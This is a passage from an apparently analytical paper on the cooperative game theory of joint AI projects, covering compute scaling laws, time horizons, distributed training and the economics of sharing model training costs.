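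If three parties hold equal amounts of compute, two of them together can reduce the reducible loss to 10% below what one achieves alone, and all three can reduce it to 16% below. Ten such parties could reach 30% below. Each new member adds less than the one before, so a game that measured a coalition's worth by its reduction in loss would not be convex. But customers don't pay for lower loss itself. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that more compute in initial training still makes models more capable, although a growing share of the improvement comes from techniques that developers apply afterwards.

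### Whether a lead in compute lasts

Because of these diminishing returns, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson predict that AI models will converge. They compare a leading developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a "meek" developer that always spends the same amount, $1,000 in their example. Both benefit from better hardware and better algorithms. Let C₀ be the compute they both start with, and let h, a and s be the yearly growth factors of computation per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and the leader's spending. After t years the gap in loss is

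A · [(ha)^t · C₀]^(−α) − A · [(has)^t · C₀]^(−α).

The paper sets h at 1.4, a at 2.8 and s at 3.57. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap first widens and then closes. With these values, it peaks about 3.3 years after the two developers were level. A subgroup that leaves a joint project is in a similar position to the meek developer if the others go on to outspend it. If the prediction holds, the disadvantage of leaving shrinks over time.

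The evidence from actual models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens have nearly caught up with the best models at any price. When Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson grouped models by size instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubt that the argument extends to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because these models are no longer just approaching a fixed distribution of human text.

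Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group at MIT, show that the prediction depends on how one measures capability. They take any measure P(C) that is smooth and never falls as compute rises. P is meek if, for all growth factors b > a > 1 and every starting level C₀,

P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as t grows,

and otherwise it is mighty. Under a meek measure, even a developer whose compute grows exponentially faster than a rival's ends up with no lasting lead.

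Every measure with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' scores rise but cannot pass the bound, and they approach the same limit because each developer's compute eventually passes any given level. Benchmarks scored from 0 to 100 are therefore meek.

If an unbounded measure P has a derivative D with respect to log log C that eventually only rises or only falls, then P is meek if and only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C)/log log C goes to zero. The leader's advantage is the area under D between the two developers' values of log log C. The distance between those values approaches a positive constant, log(log b/log a), so the advantage goes to zero if and only if D does. By L'Hôpital's rule, D and P(C)/log log C have the same limit.

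Log log C grows extremely slowly, so most unbounded measures in use are mighty. A chess engine's win rate against humans is bounded, and an engine on a cheap phone now wins essentially every game, but an engine's strength on a scale with no ceiling can keep rising with compute. Similarly, the share of correct answers is meek, but the number of nines of reliability (two for 99%, three for 99.9%) rises in proportion to log C and is mighty. At the Chinchilla exponent, however, each extra nine takes about 3 million times as much compute, so a permanent lead can still be a poor return on the money.

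The compute gap between members of a joint project usually takes a different form from the gap between the two developers in these theorems. A subgroup might hold a constant share of the project's compute, say a third, while everyone's compute grows at the same rate. The argument above then works with log C in place of log log C, because the subgroup's log C stays a constant distance below the whole project's. With the matching condition on the derivative, the project's lead vanishes if and only if P(C)/log C goes to zero. For example, the square root of log C is a mighty measure, but a threefold advantage eventually stops mattering under it.

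The theorems don't settle whether a game is convex, because they concern the size of a lead in the distant future, while convexity depends on the shape of the worth function up to the coalition's current compute. If worth equals log C, a larger project keeps its lead forever, but each additional unit of compute adds less than the last. Conversely, a bounded measure usually follows an S-shaped curve, and a game can be convex if the whole coalition is still on the lower part of that curve.

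### Time horizon as a power of compute

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. This has no upper bound and is easier to connect to economic value than loss is. Fogelson and colleagues explain its growth with a simple model. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The model completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to q and solving for n gives

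n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε.

At q = 0.5, a model with a 1% error rate per step can handle about 69 steps, and one with a 0.5% error rate about 138. Halving the error doubles the horizon. If the error per step falls as C^(−α), the horizon grows as C^α, because it is roughly proportional to the inverse of the error rate. The horizon can therefore grow without limit, even though the error rate is bounded.

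According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, limits on compute will probably slow the growth of horizons somewhat, with investment in algorithms partly compensating. When METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with new tasks in January, the long-run doubling time was still 196 days, or about seven months. Growth has since been much faster, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months according to METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

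Algorithms improved over the same period, so this trend does not show the effect of compute alone. For example, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research.

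Isolating the effect of compute requires models that share the same algorithms but differ in size. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. When log horizon is plotted against log compute, a common slope accounts for about 91% of the variation within each group of models, or 95% after a correction for models whose size and training data were out of proportion. The slope is about 0.454, so 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by roughly 0.45%. The time horizon of OpenAI's models and the company's total research compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so comparing those two trends would have suggested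 an elasticity of about 1, more than twice as high.

This is the best available estimate of how horizon responds to training compute alone, but it is based on two families of older models, and there are signs that it is too high for current systems. A curve whose slope declines with compute fits the same data slightly better, and under that curve a slowdown in compute would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the horizons of the models behind the estimate of 0.454 were rising through the 2-to-30-minute range, the same increase in compute would produce a smaller increase in horizon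 today.

If error per step fell in line with loss, the simple model of fatal errors would predict the Chinchilla exponent, but the estimate is about three times that. Part of the reason may be that agents can notice and repair mistakes. If every error were fatal, success on tasks of twice the length would be the square of the original success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. Squaring 46% gives 21%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, when squaring would have given 5%. The longer tasks may differ from the shorter ones in other ways, but success falls more slowly with length than the model predicts.

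### How steeply value must rise

The two steps from compute to worth can now be combined. Let κ be the elasticity of capability in compute, so that capability is proportional to C^κ, and let β be the elasticity of value in capability. A project with compute C is then worth a constant times

C^(κβ).

The second derivative has the sign of κβ(κβ − 1), so a game of pooled compute alone is convex if and only if κβ is at least 1. The price of chips does not affect this result if every unit costs the same, because subtracting the cost lowers a party's marginal contribution by the same amount whichever coalition the party joins.

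Another way to read the condition is that doubling capability takes 2^(1/κ) times as much compute, so it must raise value by at least that factor. The required increase depends heavily on which measure of capability matters to the buyer:

| Measure of capability | κ | Smallest β for a convex game | Required rise in value when capability doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse of reducible loss, small experiments | 0.093 | 10.8 | about 1,700 times |
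| Inverse of reducible loss, Chinchilla fit | 0.154 | 6.5 | 90 times |
| Time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues | 0.454 | 2.2 | 4.6 times |

A system that can do two-day tasks would thus have to be worth at least 4.6 times as much as one that can do one-day tasks. This could be true if, for example, the longer horizon lets a system run whole projects without supervision, but it is a strong requirement. The requirement would be weaker if the project also used the pooled chips for experiments that improve its algorithms.

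If κβ is less than 1 and the values of separate models add up, one large training run is worth less than several small ones using the same total compute. With κβ = 0.5, two parties that could each build a system worth 1 would together build one worth 1.41. They would do better to keep their training runs separate, so forming a coalition would neither add nor remove value. Under a pure power law, then, the game is convex whenever pooling compute creates value. In practice, two similar models may be worth less than the sum of their separate values, because a customer who has one has little use for the other. The gain from merging then comes from avoiding duplicate training, not from returns to compute.

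Elasticities also need not be constant. Write θ for κβ at a given level of compute. The slope of the worth function rises with compute when

θ + d ln θ / d ln C ≥ 1.

A worth function can meet this condition even where θ is below 1, if θ is rising fast enough. It can also violate the condition where θ is above 1, if θ is falling. For the game to be convex however the chips are divided among the players, the condition must hold at every quantity of chips from zero to the grand coalition's total.

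Parties could also use pooled chips to run models instead of training them. Fogelson and colleagues report that giving a model more computation on a single task improves its benchmark results and time horizon up to a point, after which more computation adds little. If the chips run extra copies of the model on separate, equally valuable tasks, worth rises linearly with the number of chips. This linear component of worth meets the convexity condition with equality, but doesn't give anyone a reason to join.

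### Thresholds, long tasks and revenue

The simplest reason for value to rise steeply is a threshold. A system may be worth little until it can complete a particular kind of work without help, and a great deal after that. Suppose three parties have equal compute and κ is 0.454. Two of them together can reach a horizon 1.37 times as long as one can alone, and all three can reach one 1.65 times as long. If the valuable work requires a horizon between 1.37 and 1.65 times a single party's, only the full group can do it, and the game is convex. If 1.3 times is enough and further improvement adds nothing, any pair is worth as much as all three, and the core is empty.

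The third party is essential only within a narrow range, and only temporarily. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' horizon grows by a factor of 1.65 in about 2.6 months. A party that kept pace with that trend on its own, including the trend's growth in compute, would reach the threshold less than three months after the joint project, or five months after it at the older doubling time of seven months. Pooling training compute among three equal parties therefore gives them a modest head start, which is valuable mainly where timing matters, as in a race where the developer of the first or best model wins most of the prize.

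Long tasks that fail at any error seem a natural source of increasing returns, because a small drop in the error rate can raise the chance of success many times over. The formula that Fogelson and colleagues use for benchmark accuracy makes it possible to check. For a task of T tokens, the probability of success is

exp(−u), with u = T · A · C^(−α).

If worth is proportional to this probability, its elasticity in compute is θ = αu, and θ falls by α% when compute rises by 1%. The slope of worth rises only if αu − α ≥ 1, or u ≥ 1 + 1/α. At α = 0.154, u must be at least 7.5, so worth is convex in compute only while the probability of success is below 0.06%. If errors fell with an exponent of 0.454 instead, the limit would be about 4%. Fragile long tasks therefore support convexity only when even the grand coalition has little chance of completing them.

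This calculation assumes a single fixed task. Value could still rise steeply if each extension of the horizon opened up much more valuable work, and whether it does is an empirical question about demand. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue "a singularly important metric" and ask for more research on how it responds to compute. They cite a tripling of OpenAI's revenue every year since 2024. They estimate that the training compute of leading models grows about 4.1 times a year and spending on it about 3 times. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of growth in each input gives a revenue elasticity of 0.78 for compute and about 1 for spending.

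These ratios are weak evidence about κβ. Better algorithms, new products and wider adoption also raised revenue, so the effect of compute alone was probably smaller than they imply. But competition may have kept prices down, in which case revenue understates the value to users. One company's growth over a short period cannot separate these effects. Without adjusting for them, the elasticity in compute is 0.78, which is below the 1 that a convex game requires.

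### Algorithms that work better at scale

The exponents above assume fixed algorithms. If better algorithms help large projects more than small ones, returns to size are higher than a scaling law for a single algorithm suggests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by retraining small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new algorithm reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss.

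Most innovations were minor and helped equally at every size. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, a type of network called the LSTM, to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the advantage of early transformers grows to 352 times. A better balance between model size and data adds another factor of 3.7. In total, the paper accounts for a gain of about 3,360 times at 2023 scale, but less than 100 times at small scale. It concludes that developers with more compute have gained more from algorithmic progress than smaller ones.

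Given the two measurements of the transformer's advantage, the LSTM's exponent must be about 0.067 if both designs follow power laws and the transformer's exponent is 0.093. Switching from LSTMs to transformers therefore raised κ by roughly 40% and lowered the β required for a convex game from about 15 to about 11. By the κβ test, this moves a joint project closer to convexity but still leaves it far away.

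These experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the larger figures depend on extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for the same pattern in released models by testing whether the effect of compute on MMLU-Pro scores grew from one period to the next, as it would if newer algorithms helped more at larger scale. The estimated changes were all positive, but none was statistically significant, so they are weak support at best. However, the test could not have detected the transformer's contribution, because the transformer was already standard when the data began in late 2022.

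For a project that starts today, the transformer's past advantage is already part of the scaling law, so what matters is whether new algorithms will also favour scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give an example of one that does not. Mixture of experts, a design that splits a transformer into specialised parts that work on different inputs, gives about a twofold efficiency gain at every size. In a series of ever larger models of this kind, the gain grows by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM but stays at about twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer.

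*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, which is common. It treats algorithmic progress as having the same effect on capability as training compute, but acknowledges that this fails if progress is faster at large scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by an order of magnitude, and dependence on scale may be one reason. Dependence on scale would also give large projects an advantage in research, because an algorithm that helps only at scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment.

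### Training across distant sites

All these calculations treat pooled compute as if it were in one building. The chips in a joint project may be in different countries, and linking them for one training run slows it down. In ordinary training, each chip or group of chips uses its own share of the data to calculate how every parameter should change, and all of them average their results before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, this means sending 200 gigabytes between sites at every step. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes at least 160 seconds. If the calculation itself takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 94% of the time.

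One solution is a much faster connection. At 10 terabits per second, the transfer above would take less than a fifth of a second. In 2023, Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centres, using its own network to synchronise them at every step. Partners in different countries would have to build or lease such links, a cost that a single site does not have.

The other solution is to communicate less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), in 2023. Every site starts with a copy of the same model and trains it separately on its own data for, say, 500 steps. Each site then calculates how its parameters changed. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site starts the next round with the updated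 model. In the example above, one 160-second exchange would follow 5,000 seconds of work, so the chips would be idle only 3% of the time.

DiLoCo's drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Each site trains its copy without the others' updates, and the average of several separately trained models can be worse than one model trained on all the data together. Longer rounds and more sites make the drift worse. In the original experiments, on models of up to 400 million parameters, eight sites matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Each site still needs enough chips to train a full copy of the model, so a partner with very little compute cannot join without additional techniques.

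Later runs have used variants of the method on larger models. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 across three continents. The chips spent 96% of their time computing when all the sites were in the United States, about 86% when some were in Europe, and 83% when they were spread around the world. In 2026, participants connected machines over the internet to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta used about 80 times as much for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so training over ordinary internet connections has been shown only well below the scale at which a joint project would want to compete.

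A 17% loss of compute, as in INTELLECT-1's worldwide configuration, sounds serious but would shorten the time horizon by only 8% at κ = 0.454. At the current pace of progress, that is about two weeks. The same low elasticity that limits the gain from pooling also limits the damage from doing it inefficiently. Whether linking the sites is worthwhile depends on comparing the two. If m equal sites keep a fraction η of their compute when linked, one joint run is worth more than m separate ones only if

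η > m^(1/(κβ) − 1).

With κβ = 1.2, two linked sites must retain at least 89% of their combined compute to do as well as they would separately, and three must retain at least 83%. At INTELLECT-1's worldwide efficiency, three sites would gain almost nothing from linking.

Stability depends on how linking losses grow with the number of sites, as well as on their size. Suppose again that κβ is 1.2 and that each of three sites is worth 1 alone. If linking loses 10% of compute however many sites take part, two linked sites are worth 2.02 and three are worth 3.29. The second site adds 1.02 and the third adds 1.27, so the game is still convex. Now suppose that linking two sites loses 5% and linking all three loses 15%. Two linked sites are then worth 2.16 and three are worth 3.08, so the group does better by linking two and letting the third train separately, for a total of 3.16. Each pair can make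 2.16 by itself, and each site belongs to two of the three pairs, so the total would have to be at least 3.24 to give every pair as much as it could make alone. The core is therefore empty, even though compute has increasing returns and every pair gains from linking.

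## One model, many users: sharing the cost of training

Pooling chips adds little value when a project's worth depends on compute alone, because even a large increase in compute improves a model only modestly. But a trained model is non-rival, meaning one party can use it without leaving less for others. If three countries train a model together, each gets the whole model. The worth of a joint project therefore depends on both how good the model is and how much use its members have for it.

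### What it costs to make and run a model

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the costs of a general-purpose AI model into three parts. Pre-training, which creates the model, is a large fixed cost that the developer pays once, however many people use the model. For Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, the compute alone cost about $130 million. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a purpose such as medical advice, adds a smaller fixed cost for each purpose. Only the cost of running the model (inference, or serving) rises with use. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens from its GPT-4o model, probably close to the cost of producing them.

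These costs create economies of scale, because the cost per use falls as use grows. They also create economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, check computer code and plan holidays, so a developer doesn't need to pre-train a new one for each purpose.

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one producer can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more can. The formal condition is that costs are subadditive. If K(q) is the cost of producing quantity q, then

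K(q₁ + q₂) < K(q₁) + K(q₂).

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning meets this condition, because the average computing cost of a query keeps falling as the number of queries grows.

When users share the cost of a model, subadditive costs make the game superadditive but not necessarily convex. Convexity requires that a newcomer cost no more to serve in a larger coalition than in a smaller one. Suppose a factory costs 10 and can supply two customers, each of whom gains 8. Any two customers together net 6. Serving a third would require a second factory, which costs more than the third customer gains, so all three together also net only 6 and the core is empty. A trained model can be copied for any number of members, but the chips that run it have limited capacity.

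### The fixed-cost game

Let bᵢ be party i's benefit from using a model, after the cost of running it, and let F be the cost of training. A coalition trains the model only if its members' summed benefit b(S) covers the cost, so

v(S) = max(0, b(S) − F).

The benefit acts as a single pooled input with a fixed cost, so the game is convex whatever benefits the parties have.

Suppose A, B and C would gain 6, 5 and 4 from a model that costs 10 to train. After paying for training, all three together make 5, A and B together make 1, and no other coalition makes anything. C adds nothing when it joins A or B alone, but adds 4 when it joins both. The Shapley value gives A and B 11/6 each and C 8/6.

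This game is identical to one that Barry O'Neill introduced in 1982 and Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed in 1985, in work on how the Talmud divides a bankrupt estate. An estate E is too small to pay creditors' claims dᵢ in full. A coalition of creditors can count on whatever remains after everyone else has received their full claims:

v(S) = max(0, E − d(N\S)).

The AI project can be written as a bankruptcy problem. Each party claims its full benefit from the model, as if training were free, and the estate is E = b(N) − F, the total benefit minus the cost of training. The estate therefore falls short of the total claims by F. For any coalition S, subtracting the claims of the parties outside S from the estate leaves E − d(N\S) = b(N) − F − b(N\S) = b(S) − F, so every coalition has the same worth in both games.

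In the example, the estate is 5 and the claims are 6, 5 and 4. A and B receive equal Shapley values because each claims at least the whole estate, and any part of a claim above 5 has no effect. In the project, the remaining members can make nothing if either A or B is missing. O'Neill's rule gives the same division. The creditors arrive in random order, each takes as much of its claim as the remaining money allows, and the rule averages the results over all orders.

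Aumann and Maschler showed that the Talmud's divisions match the nucleolus, another solution from game theory, which minimizes the largest complaint of any coalition. When the estate is less than half the total claims, as it is here, this rule pays all creditors equally, except that nobody gets more than half their claim. The table compares these divisions with one that splits the cost in proportion to benefits, and all three are in the core.

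| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the model | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Payment towards training, Shapley value | 4.17 | 3.17 | 2.67 |
| Payment, Aumann and Maschler's rule | 4.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| Payment, proportional to benefit | 4 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

Under each rule, parties with smaller benefits pay less, so members have a reason to understate how useful the model will be to them.

If every party could afford to train the model alone, a joint project of n parties saves the cost of n − 1 duplicate training runs, or (n − 1)F. The Shapley value then divides the training cost equally, so a small user pays as much as a large one.

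Fine-tuning does not change the result. The coalition pays for each area of application once, if any member needs it, and a newcomer to a larger coalition finds more areas already covered. Let w(S) be the benefits of the members of S minus all the fixed costs of serving them. Newcomers add less cost to larger coalitions, so w satisfies the convexity inequality. A coalition may also choose to serve only some of its members, in which case v(S) is the highest w of any group within S. If S′ and T′ are the best groups within S and T, then

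v(S) + v(T) = w(S′) + w(T′) ≤ w(S′∪T′) + w(S′∩T′) ≤ v(S∪T) + v(S∩T),

and the game is convex.

Once the benefits cover the cost of training, however, a newcomer adds the same amount to any coalition, so the fixed-cost game stops being convex if each newcomer adds more to the cost of cooperating than the last. Suppose three parties gain 5 each from a model that costs 1 to train, and each pair of members spends 0.4 on settling disagreements over matters such as security rules. One party alone makes 4, two make 8.6 and three make 12.8. Every merger still creates value, but a pair makes 4.30 per member and the full group only 4.27, so the core is empty. Any cost per pair makes this game non-convex, and with three equal parties the core is empty if that cost is more than a third of the training cost. A joint project can therefore tolerate more disagreement when the model is more expensive to train.

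### When quality rises with compute

The fixed-cost game assumes that every coalition would train an equally good model. Suppose instead that the members pool chips they already own, and that a larger pool gives a better model. Let M(S) be the members' total use of the model and C(S) their total training compute, and let the value of each use be proportional to C(S)^κ. Then

v(S) = M(S) · C(S)^κ.

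Take κ = 0.15, close to the Chinchilla exponent for how reducible loss falls with compute. With three equal members, each with one unit of use and one of compute, the worth grows as follows:

| Members | Value per use | Worth | The newcomer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 3.54 | 1.32 |

The game is convex even though returns to compute diminish steeply. A newcomer's chips improve the model less when the coalition is larger, but the improvement benefits more users, and the second effect is stronger. Equal members bring both use and compute, so the coalition's worth is proportional to the number of members raised to the power 1 + κ, and this exponent is always greater than 1.

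Each member gains only about 18% from joining, though, receiving 1.18 instead of 1. If the value of a use rose in proportion to the model's time horizon instead, with κ = 0.454, the gain would be about 65%. The formula also assumes that the members' uses don't compete. Two companies that want to sell the same service to the same customers can't simply add their uses together.

If members hold use and compute in different proportions, the game may not be convex. M · C^κ is a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent of 1 on use and κ on compute, so it is not ultramodular when κ is below 1. To see where convexity fails, take two small parties i and j with uses mᵢ and mⱼ and compute cᵢ and cⱼ, and consider how j's presence in coalition S changes what i adds. There are three effects:

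- i's chips now also improve the model for j's users, which adds κcᵢmⱼC^(κ−1).
- i's users benefit from j's chips, which adds κcⱼmᵢC^(κ−1).
- i's chips improve the model by less, because j's chips are already there. This subtracts κ(1 − κ)cᵢcⱼMC^(κ−2).

The game is convex if the two gains are at least as large as the loss for every pair and every coalition. Dividing by κcᵢcⱼC^(κ−1) gives

mᵢ/cᵢ + mⱼ/cⱼ ≥ (1 − κ) · M(S)/C(S).

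The condition compares how much use each party has per unit of compute with the coalition's average. At κ = 0.15, the two parties' ratios must add up to at least 85% of that average. The condition still holds if a single party has many chips and few uses, as long as every other member is near the average. But it fails when two parties both have many chips and few uses, because they contribute the same thing.

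For example, suppose D has 8 units of use and 1 of compute, while A and B each have 1 unit of use and 4 of compute. D alone is worth 8, and A and B are worth 1.23 each. A adds 3.46 when it joins D alone, but only 2.45 when it joins D and B together, so the game is not convex. The Shapley value is still in the core, and gives D 9.80 and A and B 2.05 each.

A stable division always exists, no matter who holds the chips. The function meets the conditions for the rule that gives each input its marginal product divided by the degree of returns to scale, which here is 1 + κ. At κ = 0.15, the members share 87% of the worth in proportion to their use and 13% in proportion to their compute. In the example, D gets 9.87, and A and B get 2.02 each, almost the same as under the Shapley value. A party that contributes most of the chips might well object to this split, but it can't do better by leaving,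 alone or with others.

### The case against natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that models are expensive to train and cheap to run. They argue that this is not enough to give one developer the market, for three main reasons:

- Fast following is cheap. The best model costs a great deal to train, but another developer can match it about six months later for a fraction of the cost.
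- Reinforcement learning has replaced user data as the main source of progress. Models now improve by attempting problems in virtual environments and repeating what worked. A developer with more users therefore does not automatically get a better model and then still more users, as it would under a network effect.
- Innovation is continuous. Even if one developer could serve everyone more cheaply, competition produces advances that are worth more than the duplicated training costs. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's work on growth suggests that a moderate amount of market power can even help, by rewarding developers that move ahead.

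They also point out that customers have different tastes, so one product may not suit them all.

Goldstein and Salib's best-known example of fast following is DeepSeek's V3. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million to train, and DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching GPT-4 would still have cost about $16 million when V3 appeared, 21 months after GPT-4. They acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research before the final training run, but a developer that copies the method does not need to repeat all of that research.

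Diminishing returns to compute also let followers get close to the leader with much less compute. At κ = 0.15, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gets a model worth 71% as much per use. The same small exponent limits each member's gain in the three-party example to 18%, so if followers can get close with much less compute, pooling chips to get ahead is also worth less.

All of this is consistent with subadditive costs. Goldstein and Salib concede, in an analogy with railways, that a second investment is partly wasted, but argue that the waste shrinks as costs fall. Fast following therefore changes how much a joint project gains, but not whether the game is convex. Suppose A, B and C, with benefits of 6, 5 and 4, could match the same model for 1 instead of 10. They would net 5, 4 and 3 alone and 14 together, so cooperation would add only 2. Now suppose training still costs 10,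 but an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, already gives each party a third of its benefit for free. The joint model would add a total benefit of 10, which would only cover its cost. Both games are convex, but the parties have little reason to cooperate in either.

### Prices, entry and the lag behind the frontier

Recent data support much of the argument about competition. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (June 2026) reports that its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of capabilities that only the best models had in 2023 fell far more, by a factor of about 1,000. But the average price customers paid per token barely changed, because they moved to better models. The OECD adds that AI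 agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a task can become more expensive even as the price per token falls.

New developers have also entered rapidly. By the OECD's count, the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 to 47 over the same period. The number whose models offered the best performance available at some price grew from 2 to 8 in three years, and a model usually kept that position for only a few months. Most of the new developers that Demirer and colleagues counted in 2025 released open-weight models, while the number of developers with closed models was fairly stable. The market for open models is therefore much easier to enter than the market for the most capable closed ones. The OECD still describes the industry as highly oligopolistic.

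Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, according to Demirer and colleagues, yet they accounted for less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Many customers are evidently willing to pay ten times as much for something that benchmarks don't measure. But most demand is for models less capable than the best. Programmers use models close to the frontier, while translation and role-play run mostly on weaker ones. Members of a joint project would therefore value a better model very differently depending on what they used it for.

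How far followers lag behind the leaders depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* collects its findings on particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a separate estimate by the British government's AI institute.

| What the study compared | Lag | Source |
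|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, overall, October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, overall, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyber skills, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
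| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures are consistent with Goldstein and Salib's six months, but they don't show the gap closing. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, argues that the gap repeatedly widens when a leading developer introduces a new approach, such as models that reason at length or act as agents, and narrows as others work out how to copy it.

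When progress speeds up, the same lag in months also becomes a larger gap in capability. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a follower four to seven months behind had a horizon 50% to 67% as long as the leader's. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag leaves it with 26% to 46%. Free models have therefore become a weaker substitute for the frontier, at least for long tasks, and a joint project that could reach the frontier would add more value than before.

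### How large the fixed cost is

Goldstein and Salib argue that the important number is the ratio of fixed cost to market size. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, or about 8% of OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion.

Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, suggest a higher figure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of compute in the first half of the year, or 36% of revenue. This is higher largely because Goldstein and Salib count one training run, while Anthropic also pays for experiments and unreleased models. A joint project would share the cost of the whole programme, so the higher figure is the better guide to what its members could save. If two developers with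 accounts like Anthropic's and separate customers shared one programme, they would save about 18% of their combined revenue. This is an upper estimate, because a second programme would have led to some discoveries that the first did not.

However, the trend supports Goldstein and Salib. A year earlier, the same category of spending slightly exceeded Anthropic's revenue. The company's total spending on computing fell from 201% to 55% of revenue over the same period, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

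Their claim about reinforcement learning is harder to test with market data. Korinek and Vipra agree that user data is not the main source of improvement, and that a ChatGPT user gains little directly when others join. The OECD still lists feedback from user data among the risks to competition. Even if user data no longer matters, coalitions can share the cost of virtual environments, which take skilled engineers to build but can train any number of models. This is another fixed cost that a coalition pays once, so the shift to reinforcement learning weakens network effects and strengthens the case for sharing costs.

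The evidence on innovation is also indirect. Developers quickly overtake one another's leading models, as Goldstein and Salib expect, but that doesn't show how fast a single merged developer would have advanced with the same resources.

### Whether serving gets cheaper with scale

A constant serving cost per use, like a constant price of chips, has no effect on convexity. If the cost per use falls with scale, large coalitions gain a further advantage. It is likely to fall somewhat, because a chip must read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and one read can serve many users at the same time. A provider with few customers wastes much of this capacity. Once a provider has enough requests to keep its chips full, further growth saves little.

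Anthropic's serving costs grew much more slowly than its revenue, but economies of scale may explain only part of the difference. Tom's Hardware reports that serving costs rose from $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025 to $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion. Serving costs therefore fell from 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue. But the company also had more efficient models and a different mix of products, and revenue doesn't measure how many tokens it served. Anthropic says that demand exceeded its available compute throughout, which may have held serving costs down.

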